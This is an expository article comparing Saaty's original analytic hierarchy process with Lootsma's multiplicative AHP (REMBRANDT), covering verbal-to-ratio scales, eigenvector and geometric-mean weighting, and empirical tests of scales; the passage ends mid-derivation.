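# Pairwise comparison on geometric scales: REMBRANDT and the multiplicative AHP compared with the original analytic hierarchy process

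## What the two methods do and where they differ

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) is a method of multi-criteria decision analysis, the part of decision theory that deals with ranking a limited set of options under conflicting criteria. A person compares the options two at a time and says which is better and roughly by how much, and a calculation turns the answers into a score for each option. The mathematician Thomas L. Saaty developed the method in the 1970s. In the 1980s Freerk Lootsma, a professor at Delft University of Technology, kept Saaty's questions but replaced most of the arithmetic. Lootsma's variant is called the multiplicative AHP, and Saaty's method is called the original AHP.

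### A choice among three cars

A buyer is choosing among three cars. Car A costs the most and rarely breaks down, car C is cheap and breaks down often, and car B falls between them in both respects. The cars are the *alternatives*, and price and reliability are the *criteria* by which the buyer judges them. Lootsma (1990) uses a car purchase with the same two criteria in *The French and the American school in multi-criteria decision analysis*. A *hierarchy* arranges the elements of the decision in levels, with the goal (buy the best car) at the top, the criteria beneath it, and the alternatives at the bottom.

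*The Analytic Hierarchy Process* (R. W. Saaty, 1987) describes a deeper hierarchy for the Finnish parliament's decision about a new power plant. It has three main criteria (the national economy; health, safety and environment; political factors), nine subcriteria below them, and three alternatives (a coal-fired plant, a nuclear plant, or no big plant). This hierarchy requires thirteen sets of comparisons, compared with three for the cars.

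For each pair, the buyer says which item does better on the criterion and by how much. A set of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the buyer answers three questions about reliability, three about price, and one about which criterion matters more. Suppose the buyer judges that, on reliability, A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and A is definitely better than C. On price, C is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than A, and C is definitely better than A. Reliability is slightly more important than price.

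The original AHP turns these seven answers into final scores of 0.504 for A, 0.258 for B and 0.238 for C. The multiplicative AHP gives 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196. The order is the same, but B's lead over C grows from 0.020 to 0.115.

### Comparison matrices and weights

It is easier to see where such numbers come from if the buyer states ratios directly instead of giving verbal answers, for example, that A is twice as good as B on reliability and B is three times as good as C. A *comparison matrix* holds these ratios. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$, written $a_{ij}$, estimates how many times better $i$ is than $j$.

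| Reliability | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each mirror entry is a reciprocal, $a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$. R. W. Saaty makes this property, *reciprocity*, the first axiom of the AHP. For example, if one stone is five times as heavy as another, the other must be one-fifth as heavy. Since every item also equals itself, three of the nine entries determine the other six.

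The matrix is also *consistent*, meaning that $a_{ij} \times a_{jk} = a_{ik}$ for any three items. Here 2 × 3 = 6, so comparing A with C directly gives the same result as comparing them through B. The columns of a consistent matrix are proportional. Each column above is in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1, which gives the relative weights of A, B and C. Dividing these numbers by their total, 10, makes them add up to one and gives the *weight vector* (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This step, called *normalisation*, is a convention, because the comparisons determine only the ratios between the weights.

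Two other calculations give the same weights, and each method uses a different one. The original AHP uses the *eigenvector method*. Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, starts from the fact that multiplying a consistent matrix by its weight vector gives $n$ times that vector. For car A the sum is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.1 = 1.8, which is three times 0.6, and the rows for B and C likewise give three times 0.3 and three times 0.1. A nonzero vector that a matrix only multiplies by a number is an eigenvector, and the number is its eigenvalue. The multiplicative AHP uses the *geometric mean method*, which multiplies the $n$ entries in each row and takes the $n$-th root of the product. The rows give the cube roots of 12, 1.5 and 1/18, or about 2.29, 1.14 and 0.38, which are again in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1.

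The eigenvector and the geometric mean give the same weights when a matrix is consistent, but people's answers seldom are. In one of Saaty's examples, a comparison of national wealth, the United States rates 4 against the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union rates 7 against China. Consistency would require the United States to rate 28 against China, but it rates 9. No set of weights can reproduce all three entries, so any rule can only approximate them. The two rules still give the same weights for three items, but they may differ for four or more.

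### From answers to final scores

Both methods follow the same route. The analyst

1. codes each verbal answer as a ratio and enters it in a comparison matrix, one matrix per criterion;
2. derives from each matrix a weight for every alternative, its *single-criterion score* (Lootsma's term is impact score);
3. checks how far the answers contradict one another;
4. codes the comparison of the criteria and derives criterion weights;
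5. combines scores and criterion weights into one final score per alternative.

In the original AHP, "slightly better" becomes 3 and "definitely better" becomes 5, so the reliability matrix has 3 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 5 for A over C. Saaty's *How To Make A Decision* has the same matrix in an example about hospice care, with weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.11. The matrix is inconsistent, because the first two judgments imply 3 × 3 = 9 for A over C, but the inconsistency is mild. Its *consistency ratio*, which compares a matrix's inconsistency with the average for matrices of random entries, is 0.033, and Saaty allows about 0.05 for a matrix of this size. For price, the weights are the same but with A and C swapped. The 3 for reliability over price gives criterion weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The final score is a *weighted sum*, so car A receives 0.75 × 0.637 + 0.25 × 0.105 = 0.504.

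The multiplicative AHP turns each answer into a *gradation index*, a whole number from −8 to +8. "Slightly better" is 2, "definitely better" is 4, and odd numbers are for hesitation between grades. The ratio is the *progression factor*, here 2, raised to the power of the index, so these two answers give 2² = 4 and 2⁴ = 16. Since 4 × 4 = 16, the answers that were slightly inconsistent on Saaty's scale are perfectly consistent on Lootsma's. The reliability scores are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, or 0.762, 0.190 and 0.048 after normalisation. For the criteria the progression factor is √2, so "slightly more important" means a ratio of 2, and the criterion weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The method then combines the scores in a *weighted product*, with the criterion weights as exponents. Using the unnormalised scores, A gets $16^{2/3} \times 1^{1/3} = 6.35$, B gets $4^{2/3} \times 4^{1/3} = 4$ and C gets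 $1^{2/3} \times 16^{1/3} = 2.52$. Dividing by their total gives 0.493, 0.311 and 0.196.

If the buyer instead considers price and reliability equally important, the two methods rank the cars differently. The weighted product ties all three, because A loses on price by the same ratio that it gains on reliability. The original AHP gives A and C 0.371 each and puts B last with 0.258. The difference comes entirely from the original AHP adding scores instead of multiplying them, since a weighted product of Saaty's single-criterion scores would also tie all three cars.

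The table lists each method's choices in general form. Its entries for the multiplicative AHP follow Lootsma's *Scale Sensitivity and Rank Preservation in a Multiplicative Variant*.

| Step | Original AHP | Multiplicative AHP |
|---|---|---|
| Question for each pair | Which is better, and how strongly? | The same |
| Ratios for alternatives | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 for the main grades; 2, 4, 6, 8 between them | $\exp(\gamma\delta)$ for gradation index $\delta$; with $\gamma = \ln 2 \approx 0.7$ the main grades are 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 |
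| Weights from one matrix | Principal right eigenvector | Geometric mean of each row; least squares on the logarithms if some comparisons are missing |
| Inconsistency | Consistency ratio, with a usual limit of 0.10 | Squared residuals of the logarithmic fit |
| Ratios for criteria | The same 1–9 scale | A geometric scale with factor √2: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 for the main grades |
| Final score of alternative $j$ | $\sum_i c_i s_{ij}$ | $\prod_i s_{ij}^{\,c_i}$, then normalised |
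| Depth of hierarchy | Any number of levels | Two levels: criteria and alternatives |

In the formulas, $c_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the score of alternative $j$ under it. The *scale parameter* $\gamma$ is the natural logarithm of the progression factor. The label "strong" stands for 5 on Saaty's scale but for gradation index 6 on Lootsma's, which is one main grade higher. Lootsma does not rule out hierarchies with more levels, but he objects that nobody has defined what the relative importance of a sub-criterion means, and he wants that studied before anyone uses such hierarchies in practice.

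In *Comparison of the REMBRANDT system with analytic hierarchy process*, Olson, Fliedner and Currie (1995) applied both methods to a faculty group's choice of a textbook and saw no noticeable difference for users, because the input was the same. They list technical differences in the ratio scale, the calculation of single-criterion scores and the rule for combining those scores.

### Where the methods came from

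Saaty developed the AHP between 1971 and 1975 at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. His 1977 paper in the *Journal of Mathematical Psychology* already contains the whole method: reciprocal matrices, the eigenvector, the 1–9 scale, the hierarchy and the weighted sum. He published a book, *The Analytic Hierarchy Process*, in 1980.

Lootsma began as a user of Saaty's method, which he applied in a 1980 paper to the nomination of a senior professor of operations research, with three candidates and seven criteria. By the end of the decade he thought that the 1–9 scale and the eigenvector rested on "doubtful grounds", and that the weighted sum did not suit scores whose ratios alone have meaning. J. G. de Graan had proposed logarithmic least squares as a replacement for the eigenvector at a conference in Cambridge in 1980. Lootsma's papers from 1987 onwards replaced the 1–9 scale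 with geometric scales, for which he drew on psychophysics, the study of how sensation follows physical stimuli. In 1990 he conceded that he and his colleagues still could not properly explain the underlying theory to decision makers. *Scale sensitivity in the multiplicative AHP and SMART* (1993) gave a fuller statement of it.

L. Rog, also at Delft, developed the REMBRANDT program. *Context-Related Scaling of Human Judgement in the Multiplicative AHP, SMART, and ELECTRE* (Lootsma, 1993) gives the full name as "Ratio Estimation in Magnitudes or deci-Bells to Rate Alternatives which are Non-DominaTed". Decibels are a logarithmic measure of ratios, and an alternative is non-dominated if no other is at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The "or" in the name reflects the program's two methods, the multiplicative AHP and SMART (Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique). In SMART,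 the decision maker grades each alternative directly, as a teacher marks pupils, and Lootsma treats differences between grades as logarithms of ratios.

Two other methods share parts of the multiplicative AHP. Row geometric mean procedures derive weights from a comparison matrix in the same way but don't require a geometric scale, and some analysts use them with judgements on Saaty's 1–9 scale. The weighted product model raises an alternative's measured value on each criterion to the power of that criterion's weight, then multiplies the results. It needs no pairwise comparison of the alternatives.

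### Judging between them without a true ranking

The right ranking of three cars depends on the buyer's preferences, which the questions are meant to bring out, so nobody can look up the correct answer. Much of the dispute is therefore about which properties a sound procedure should have. Lootsma proves, for instance, that in the multiplicative AHP, changing the progression factor for the alternatives never changes the order of the final scores. Such a proof shows that a method has a property, but not that the property is worth insisting on, and the parties sometimes disagree outright about that. Early utility theorists took it as an axiom that a new, irrelevant alternative must not reorder the old ones, whereas Saaty thinks that such a reversal may simply reflect how people choose.

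Some single comparisons have known answers, and Saaty used them from the start. In one test, people compared six cities in pairs, judging how much farther one was from Philadelphia than the other. The eigenvector gave Tokyo 0.397 of the total distance, Cairo 0.263 and Montreal 0.027; the true shares are 0.361, 0.278 and 0.019. In another, people lifted five objects by hand, including a typewriter and a radio, and the calculated weights differed from the actual shares by 0.016 (root mean square). These results are good evidence that paired judgements can recover a quantity people have some feel for. However, each test uses the scale and the eigenvector together, so it cannot separate their effects on accuracy. The tests also do not assess how the method combines criteria, since each involves only one.

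The remaining question is how often the methods disagree when given the same input, and on what sort of problem. Stam and Duarte Silva, in *On multiplicative priority rating methods for the AHP*, ran simulations to learn whether the multiplicative version substantially changes rankings or is mainly of theoretical interest. Frequent disagreement would show that the choice of method matters, but not which method to choose. Agreement is weaker evidence that a ranking is right than it seems, because both methods start from the same pairwise judgments and would carry forward any errors in them.

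## Turning verbal judgements into ratios

The two methods give similar ratios for the car buyer's "slightly better", 3 in the original AHP and 4 in the multiplicative AHP, but at the top of the scale the original uses 9 and the multiplicative version uses 256.

### Saaty's 1–9 scale

On Saaty's scale, 1 stands for equal importance or preference, 3 for moderate, 5 for strong, 7 for very strong and 9 for extreme. The even numbers are for judgements that fall between two labels. The numbers are ratios, so a buyer who calls A moderately better than B is treated as saying that A is three times as good.

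In *A New Pairwise Comparison Scale for Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Yıldırım (2019) collects the reasons for the 1–9 scale. Whole numbers are simple to use. The psychologist George Miller found that people can handle only about seven pieces of information at once, which is a reason to keep the list of grades short. Saaty also requires the compared items to be *homogeneous* (roughly similar in size), so he keeps the upper limit at 9. He also appealed to the Weber–Fechner law of sensation. He tested the 1–9 scale alongside about twenty others and kept it because of the results.

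The case for the numbers 1 to 9 depends mostly on the trials. Miller's limit restricts the number of grades but not their values, so nine grades could equally be numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Homogeneity restricts the range of the numbers but not their spacing. *Influence of aggregation and measurement scale on ranking a compromise alternative* (Ishizaka, Balkenborg and Kaplan, 2009) objects that Saaty's examples concern measurable things such as the areas of figures, while people mostly use the AHP for subjective questions.

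### Lootsma's derivation from car prices

Lootsma starts with a car buyer who will pay between 20,000 guilders (a modest Renault 5) and 40,000 guilders (a well-equipped Renault 21). Since every acceptable car costs at least 20,000, he assumes that the buyer responds to the amount above that minimum, not to the full price. Ratios of full prices would not express how strongly the buyer feels about differences near the bottom of the range, where 21,250 is only 5% more than 20,300.

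He then divides the range into steps that feel equally large. Weber's law, from 1834, states that the smallest difference a person can notice in a stimulus is proportional to the stimulus. Lootsma treats each step on the price range as practically such a smallest difference. If $e_p$ is the increment above the minimum price at step $p$, then

$$e_p - e_{p-1} = \varepsilon\, e_{p-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_p = (1+\varepsilon)^p\, e_0 .$$

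The increments therefore grow geometrically, with progression factor $1+\varepsilon$. Weber's law does not determine this factor. Lootsma sets it to 2 based on evidence from other fields, and he allows six steps after the first because language has few clearly distinct grades. The last increment has to cover the whole range of 20,000 guilders, so the first is 20,000/64, or about 300 guilders.

| Step | Increment (guilders) | Approximate price | Description |
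|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 312.50 | 20,300 | cheap |
| 1 | 625 | 20,600 | between the two |
| 2 | 1,250 | 21,200 | somewhat more expensive |
| 3 | 2,500 | 22,500 | between the two |
| 4 | 5,000 | 25,000 | more expensive |
| 5 | 10,000 | 30,000 | between the two |
| 6 | 20,000 | 40,000 | much more expensive |

The increments of the three more expensive grades are 4, 16 and 64 times that of the cheap car. Lootsma assigns these ratios to "somewhat more", "more" and "much more". The same ratios apply between any two cars, so a car at 25,000 is somewhat more expensive than one at 21,200.

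For reliability, the buyer instead looks down from the best possible value. If the buyer considers only cars that are at least 95% reliable, the first step down from 100% is 5/64, or about 0.08 of a percentage point. Reliable cars are then at 99.9%, somewhat less reliable ones at 99.7%, less reliable ones at 98.7% and much less reliable ones at 95%. For both price and reliability, Lootsma measures each car's distance from a target and takes relative performance as the inverse ratio of the distances. The car at 21,200 is therefore four times as good on price as the car at 25,000.

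Lootsma leaves readers to decide whether the price levels suit the words, and there is room for doubt. A car at 40,000 guilders is only "somewhat more expensive" than one at 25,000, because the scale compares the amounts above 20,000, and 20,000 is four times 5,000. The same phrase covers the difference between 20,300 and 21,200, although that gap is only about 900 guilders, compared with 15,000 for the first pair.

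The ratios also depend heavily on the minimum. With a minimum of 20,000, the cars at 21,250 and 25,000 have increments of 1,250 and 5,000, a ratio of 4. If the buyer's minimum is 18,000 instead, the increments become 3,250 and 7,000, and the ratio drops to 2.15. A car priced exactly at the minimum has an increment of zero, so it would be infinitely better on price than any more expensive car.

To combine price with reliability, Lootsma has to express both on one dimension, which he calls desirability. "Somewhat cheaper" and "somewhat more reliable" both become "somewhat more desirable", and he assumes that desirability varies over the same range under every criterion. He reports that this assumption failed in debates about the Dutch electricity supply. Some participants discussed the options calmly under several criteria, but their feelings became disproportionately strong once the group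 reached nuclear safety.

### The rule for any scale

In general form, the multiplicative AHP codes a judgement about items $j$ and $k$ as

$$r_{jk} = \exp(\gamma\,\delta_{jk}),$$

where the gradation index $\delta_{jk}$ corresponds to the difference between the two step numbers in the car example and $\gamma$ is the scale parameter. Lootsma gives the labels in terms of desirability, from "somewhat" to "vastly" more desirable, or equivalently as weak, definite, strong and very strong preference.

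The *natural scale* has a progression factor of 2 ($\gamma \approx 0.7$). Lootsma had earlier used a *short scale* ($\gamma = 0.5$) and a *long scale* ($\gamma = 1$), and he kept both to check how much the results depend on the choice of scale.

| Judgement | $\delta$ | Short scale | Natural scale | Long scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally desirable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat more desirable | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 7.4 |
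| Definitely more desirable | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 54.6 |
| Much more desirable | 6 | 20.1 | 64 | 403 |
| Vastly more desirable | 8 | 54.6 | 256 | 2,981 |

The three scales assign very different ratios to the strongest judgements, but under a single criterion the choice of scale affects only how far apart the scores are, not their order.

### Where the factor of 4 comes from

The car example illustrates the factor but cannot show that it is correct, because Lootsma assumed it from the start. His evidence for the factor is a set of cases in which people divide a range into a few categories.

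- European history, counted back from 1985, has major turning points 38, 170, 500, 1,550 and 5,000 years ago. The average factor between them is 3.3, or 1.8 once he inserts further dates such as 1914 and 1700.
- Industrial planning horizons run from one week through one month, four months, one year and four years to ten years, with a factor of 3.5.
- Nations fall into groups of about 4, 15, 60, 200 and 1,000 million inhabitants, with a factor of 4.0. Intermediate groups bring it down to 2.0.
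- Sounds range from whispering at 40 decibels through conversation at 60, electric mowers at 80 and farm tractors at 100 to jets during take-off at 120. A step of 20 decibels multiplies the felt loudness by about 4.
- Light, from starlight to summer sun, also goes up in steps of 20 decibels, again with a factor of about 4 in felt brightness.

These very different lists give strikingly similar factors, but Lootsma chose the entries, and different turning points would give a different factor. He concedes that the list of nations has a European bias and that the figures for sound and light are rough. He found no comparable categories for taste, smell and touch, and he does not count this as evidence either way.

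The lists also contain different kinds of quantity. Years, weeks and inhabitants are physical quantities, and the factor of about 4 comes directly from the figures. A step of 20 decibels is a factor of 100 in physical intensity, which becomes 4 only after conversion into felt loudness. If the comparison is between felt quantities, the factors agree only if a nation's felt size is proportional to its population, and nothing in the list shows that. Lootsma also uses these cases to interpret verbal judgements, but the fact that historians mark off periods of increasing length is not in itself a reason to think that a buyer who says "somewhat better" means four times as good.

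An earlier comparison is more relevant because it used actual judgements and one of its two methods needs no verbal scale. Lootsma and his colleagues collected graded judgements from groups and calculated weights on geometric scales with several values of $\gamma$. They then discarded the grades, kept only which item each person preferred, and calculated weights with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates the values of items from how often people prefer one to another. For practical purposes, the two sets of weights were close enough when $\gamma$ lay between 0.5 and 1. However, the comparison assumes that group members share the same underlying values and differ only by random disturbances. The interval is also wide, since it allows any ratio from 2.7 to 7.4 for "somewhat better".

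### Inconsistency from the scale itself

Lootsma objects that the numbers on the 1–9 scale lack a foundation. In his conference paper, he also argues that the scale introduces inconsistencies "which are not present in the mind of the decision maker". For example, the buyer's answers about reliability, in which two "somewhat better" steps lead to "definitely better", are exactly consistent on the geometric scale but mildly inconsistent on Saaty's, although the words do not sound contradictory.

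The example assumes that two "somewhat" steps add up to "definitely". If the buyer instead calls A *much* better than C, the judgement is recorded as 64 on the geometric scale, four times as large as the 4 × 4 = 16 needed for consistency. On Saaty's scale it is recorded as 7, against the 3 × 3 = 9 needed, which is nearly consistent, with a consistency ratio of about 0.006. So the geometric scale avoids artificial inconsistency only for people whose verbal grades add up in the same way as its index.

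A related problem is that both scales have an upper limit. Saaty's ends at 9. Cavallo and Ishizaka (2022), in *Evaluating scales for pairwise comparisons*, give the example of someone who enters 4 for one pair and 5 for the next, so that consistency would require 20 for the third. Among Saaty's main grades above 1, only the product 3 × 3 stays on the scale. Lootsma's scale allows more combinations. "Somewhat" followed by "much" still fits, but "definitely" followed by "much" gives an index of 10, above the maximum of 8. Salo and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the Measurement of Preferences in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, trace undesirable effects to the upper bound and discrete steps of any ratio scale.

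Low inconsistency is a poor reason for choosing a scale. If every label stood for a number between 1 and 1.01, almost any set of answers would look consistent. Hayashi (1999), in *Rethinking Weight Elicitation for Analytic Hierarchies*, calculated Saaty's inconsistency index for all possible matrices of three items. The average was 0.52 on the 1–9 scale and 0.27 on a rival scale with smaller numbers in the middle, so comparing the two scales by the raw index is biased towards the second.

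### Sensation, ratios and differences

Both sides draw on psychophysics. In 1860, Gustav Fechner added to Weber's law the assumption that every just noticeable difference produces the same increase in sensation. If $s$ is the stimulus and $\psi$ the sensation, then $\Delta\psi$ is proportional to $\Delta s/s$, so $\psi$ grows with the logarithm of $s$. Stimuli that increase by a constant factor then produce sensations that rise in equal steps, like Saaty's 1, 2, 3 and so on.

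Franz Brentano suggested in 1874 that the increase in sensation is instead proportional to the sensation already present. In that case $\Delta\psi/\psi$ is proportional to $\Delta s/s$, and integration gives a power law:

$$\frac{\psi_1}{\psi_2} = \left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^{\beta}.$$

S. S. Stevens proposed this as the general law in 1957, based on evidence from many senses. For a tone of 1,000 hertz, the exponent $\beta$ is about 0.3. Raising the tone by 10 decibels multiplies its physical intensity by ten, so it seems about twice as loud, since $10^{0.3}$ is about 2.

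Lootsma answers Saaty's appeal to Fechner by pointing out that psychophysics had generally accepted Stevens' law in place of Fechner's. He adds that the 1–9 scale is neither geometric nor arithmetic. With reciprocals included, as in the series 1/5, 1/3, 1, 3, 5, neither the differences nor the ratios are constant. His reply weakens Saaty's argument but does not justify the number 4, because a power law turns constant stimulus ratios into constant sensation ratios whatever their size.

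Warren Torgerson's 1961 work is more directly relevant to the questions used in the AHP. As Lootsma reports it, Torgerson observed that people perceive only one quantitative relation between two stimuli, which they report as a difference on a scale with equal steps and as a ratio on a geometric scale. Experiments with pairs cannot show which report is correct, because both describe the same relation. Later researchers, including Clairice Veit and Michael Birnbaum, confirmed this and then ran experiments with four stimuli, in which people judged, for instance, the ratio of two differences. Lootsma infers from those experiments that the basic operation is subtraction. Salo and Hämäläinen reach a similar view from value theory, arguing that the comparisons in the AHP make sense as statements about differences in preference.

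This supports the form of Lootsma's rule. If people judge differences, the gradation index records those differences, and an exponential function converts them into ratios. However, the findings do not support a particular $\gamma$, because any positive value yields ratios that correspond to the same differences. A factor of 1.5 per grade would fit Torgerson's observation as well as a factor of 4. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) make a related distinction between the subjective value of a stimulus and the number a person reports for it. If an experimenter offers 20 categories instead of 9, the reported numbers change, but there is no reason to think the sensation does.

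### What people mean by the words

Experimenters can also ask people directly what ratio a phrase stands for. Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997), in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements*, had subjects adjust the heights of bars on a screen to match a verbal statement. The subjects also used the verbal labels to compare the areas of figures with different shapes. The meaning of the labels varied between people and with the set of items being compared. Some alternative scales gave more accurate estimates and more consistent matrices than the 1–9 scale.

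*A Comparison of Verbal and Numerical Judgements in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Huizingh and Vrolijk, 1996) cites a finding by Pöyhönen and her colleagues that the 1–9 scale overestimates the ratios people attach to the words. Huizingh and Vrolijk had 180 students in Groningen choose a room to rent; half compared the options in words and half in numbers. They also found that the table for converting words into numbers tended to exaggerate preferences. The numerical answers predicted the students' evaluations slightly better than the verbal ones, but the difference was not significant. They conclude that the comfort of using words may justify a small loss of accuracy.

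If 3 is already too high for "moderately", then 4 is worse, and the gap widens with every grade. The finding that meanings shift with the set of items is more favourable to Lootsma, who expects the same physical ratio to be described in different words when the range of acceptable values changes. It is a problem for any fixed table of numbers, including Saaty's.

People also seem to choose their words without much regard for the numbers those words stand for. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, compares how often subjects used each label under two codings. Subjects chose "strongly more important" in 22% of comparisons when it stood for 5 and in 18% when it stood for 2.33. "Extremely more important" stood for 9 in both codings, and subjects chose it in 6% of comparisons under the first and 7% under the second. Pöyhönen suspects that the numbers people give often reflect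 little more than a rank order. An analyst who doubles the ratio for a label therefore cannot count on people to use that label less often.

Hurley and Finan (1999) share Lootsma's complaint that strict use of the 1–9 numbers can induce inconsistency, and their remedy is to calibrate the verbal scale to the person using it. This again gives a geometric scale with a single parameter, which marginally outperforms Saaty's on what they call limited evidence. Their result supports a geometric progression, but not necessarily a steep one. *Contribution of the ratio scale of expert judgments*, by Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana, lists for comparison a version with a factor of 1.25 per main grade, so the strongest label means a ratio of 2.44, compared with 256 on Lootsma's scale.

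### Rival scales and a test with city distances

The best-known alternative to both scales is the *balanced scale*, which Salo and Hämäläinen proposed because the 1–9 numbers distribute weights unevenly. With two items, a judgement of 1 gives each a weight of 0.5, and a judgement of 2 raises the better item's weight to 0.67, but going from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. On the balanced scale, the better item's weight $w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05, and each judgement is assigned the ratio $w/(1-w)$. This gives 1, 1.5, 2.33, 4 and 9 for the main grades. With more than two items, the weights are no longer exactly evenly spaced.

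The *power scale* squares Saaty's numbers, so its main grades are 1, 9, 25, 49 and 81. Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas tested it in 1987, together with a square-root scale, and preferred 1–9. Ishizaka and colleagues object that Harker and Vargas relied on a single example. Their own *logarithmic scale* is meant to give compromise candidates a better chance. They imagined an employer choosing among a strong engineer who sells badly, a strong seller who is a weak engineer, and a candidate who is middling at both, with equal weight on the two skills. Across all sufficiently consistent judgements, the middling candidate never won on the geometric and power scales with a weighted sum, and rarely won with a weighted product. The logarithmic scale with a weighted product picked that candidate most often. Whether this is an advantage depends on the decision, because they judged the scales by consumer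 theory's assumption that people prefer a mixture to either extreme.

Cavallo and Ishizaka tested eight scales. They asked 66 architecture students in Naples which of two cities is farther from Naples and by how much, in words from "weakly" to "absolutely" farther. The cities came in three sets, one in the surrounding region, one in Italy and one in Europe. The students could see a map and the distances in kilometres. The researchers removed 14 students who had named the wrong city or contradicted themselves, coded the answers of the other 52 on each scale, and compared the results with the true distance ratios. The error is the factor by which a coded ratio is typically too large or too small, so a perfect scale would score 1. The table shows seven of the eight scales.

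| Scale | Main grades | Error, region | Error, Italy | Error, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse linear | 1, 1.29, 1.8, 3, 9 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| Square root | 1, 1.73, 2.24, 2.65, 3 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 2.07 |
| Balanced | 1, 1.5, 2.33, 4, 9 | 1.31 | 1.64 | 1.84 |
| Logarithmic | 1, 2, 2.58, 3, 3.32 | 1.37 | 1.51 | 2.12 |
| Saaty's 1–9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2.14 | 2.77 | 2.27 |
| Lootsma's natural scale | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | 4.40 | 11.82 | 10.44 |
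| Power | 1, 9, 25, 49, 81 | 6.63 | 13.48 | 9.76 |

The *inverse linear scale*, which replaces Saaty's number $x$ with $9/(10-x)$, performed best overall. Counting each student on each of the three problems as a separate case, it was the closest match in 93 of 156 cases. Lootsma's scale was closest in one case and Saaty's in none, although Saaty's scale had far smaller average errors than Lootsma's.

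A factor of 4 per main grade does badly in this test as a translation of words into physical ratios, partly because of the cities used. In the regional set the largest true ratio is 2.12, so anyone who says "weakly farther" will overshoot on Lootsma's scale. But his scale was still off by a factor of about ten in the European set, where Moscow is more than twelve times as far from Naples as Rome is.

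In Lootsma's defence, he never applied his ratios to raw quantities. Caserta is 25 kilometres from Naples and Avellino 45, a ratio of 1.8, but measured from a minimum of 20 kilometres the distances are 5 and 25, a ratio of 5. The students were also judging distance, not desirability. Measuring from a minimum makes his factor hard to test, though, because anyone free to choose the minimum can make almost any factor fit. On the evidence so far, a geometric progression is a reasonable model of graded judgements, while the value 4 rests on Lootsma's analogies and the broad agreement with the Bradley–Terry results.

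A test on preferences avoids part of this difficulty. Vrolijk and Huizingh (1996), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Scale Sensitivity in the AHP*, asked 89 people to compare the features of apartments in words. They coded the answers on the 1–9 scale, the inverse linear scale, the balanced scale and Lootsma's natural scale, and used each version to predict how the same people would evaluate whole apartments. The four scales differed significantly in how well they predicted these evaluations. In their summary, Vrolijk and Huizingh do not identify a best scale, and they call for research into which scale suits which decision.

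Sáenz-Royo and Chiclana compared seven scales, including Lootsma's, using a mathematical model of an expert instead of human subjects. The simulated expert is more likely to err when the alternatives are close in value or when its expertise is low. The balanced scale gave the best expected performance and the power scale the worst, but they differed by less than 8% when the expert worked with words alone, without knowing the numbers behind them. The result depends on the form of error that the model assumes, but it suggests that a scale can misstate ratios severely and still lead to a good choice.

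## Deriving weights from one comparison matrix

Once a scale has turned the verbal answers into ratios, the next step is to derive one weight per alternative, although the ratios usually contradict one another to some degree. The eigenvector and the geometric mean always agree on three alternatives, so an example that separates them needs at least four. Calvo and Mazurek (2026), in *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, use this one:

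| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **2** | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| **4** | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

Both Saaty's scale and Lootsma's natural scale include the value 2, which corresponds to gradation index 1 on Lootsma's, so any difference between the weights comes from the calculation.

Alternatives 2 and 3 tie with each other, and each has one win and one loss by a factor of 2. Alternative 2 beats 4 and loses to 1, while alternative 3 beats 1 and loses to 4. Some of the judgements form a cycle, since 1 beats 2, 2 beats 4 and 4 beats 1. The consistency ratio is 0.21, about twice the usual limit, so Saaty would want the person to reconsider some answers before anyone used the weights.

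### The eigenvector method

Saaty's weights are the positive vector $w$ that satisfies

$$Aw=\lambda_{\max}w,\qquad\text{or, row by row,}\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}w_j ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $A$. Since $a_{ij}$ estimates $w_i/w_j$, each term $a_{ij}w_j$ estimates $w_i$ from a single comparison, and row $i$ supplies $n$ such estimates. In a consistent matrix they are all equal and $\lambda_{\max}=n$. In an inconsistent matrix they differ and $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds $n$, but their sums are still proportional to the weights. A theorem by Oskar Perron guarantees that a matrix of positive numbers has exactly one positive eigenvector, apart from rescaling.

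The usual way to find it is *power iteration*. This method starts with equal weights, multiplies them by the matrix, rescales the result to add up to one, and repeats the last two steps until the weights stop changing.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.297 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.293 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 0.260 | 0.234 | 0.288 |
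| 4 | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.235 | 0.289 |

Later rounds move no weight by as much as 0.001, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 4.573. The first round only adds up each row, so 2 and 3 tie. In the second round, the win over 4 counts for more than the win over 1, because 4 now has a larger weight. Subtracting the equation for row 3 from the equation for row 2 gives

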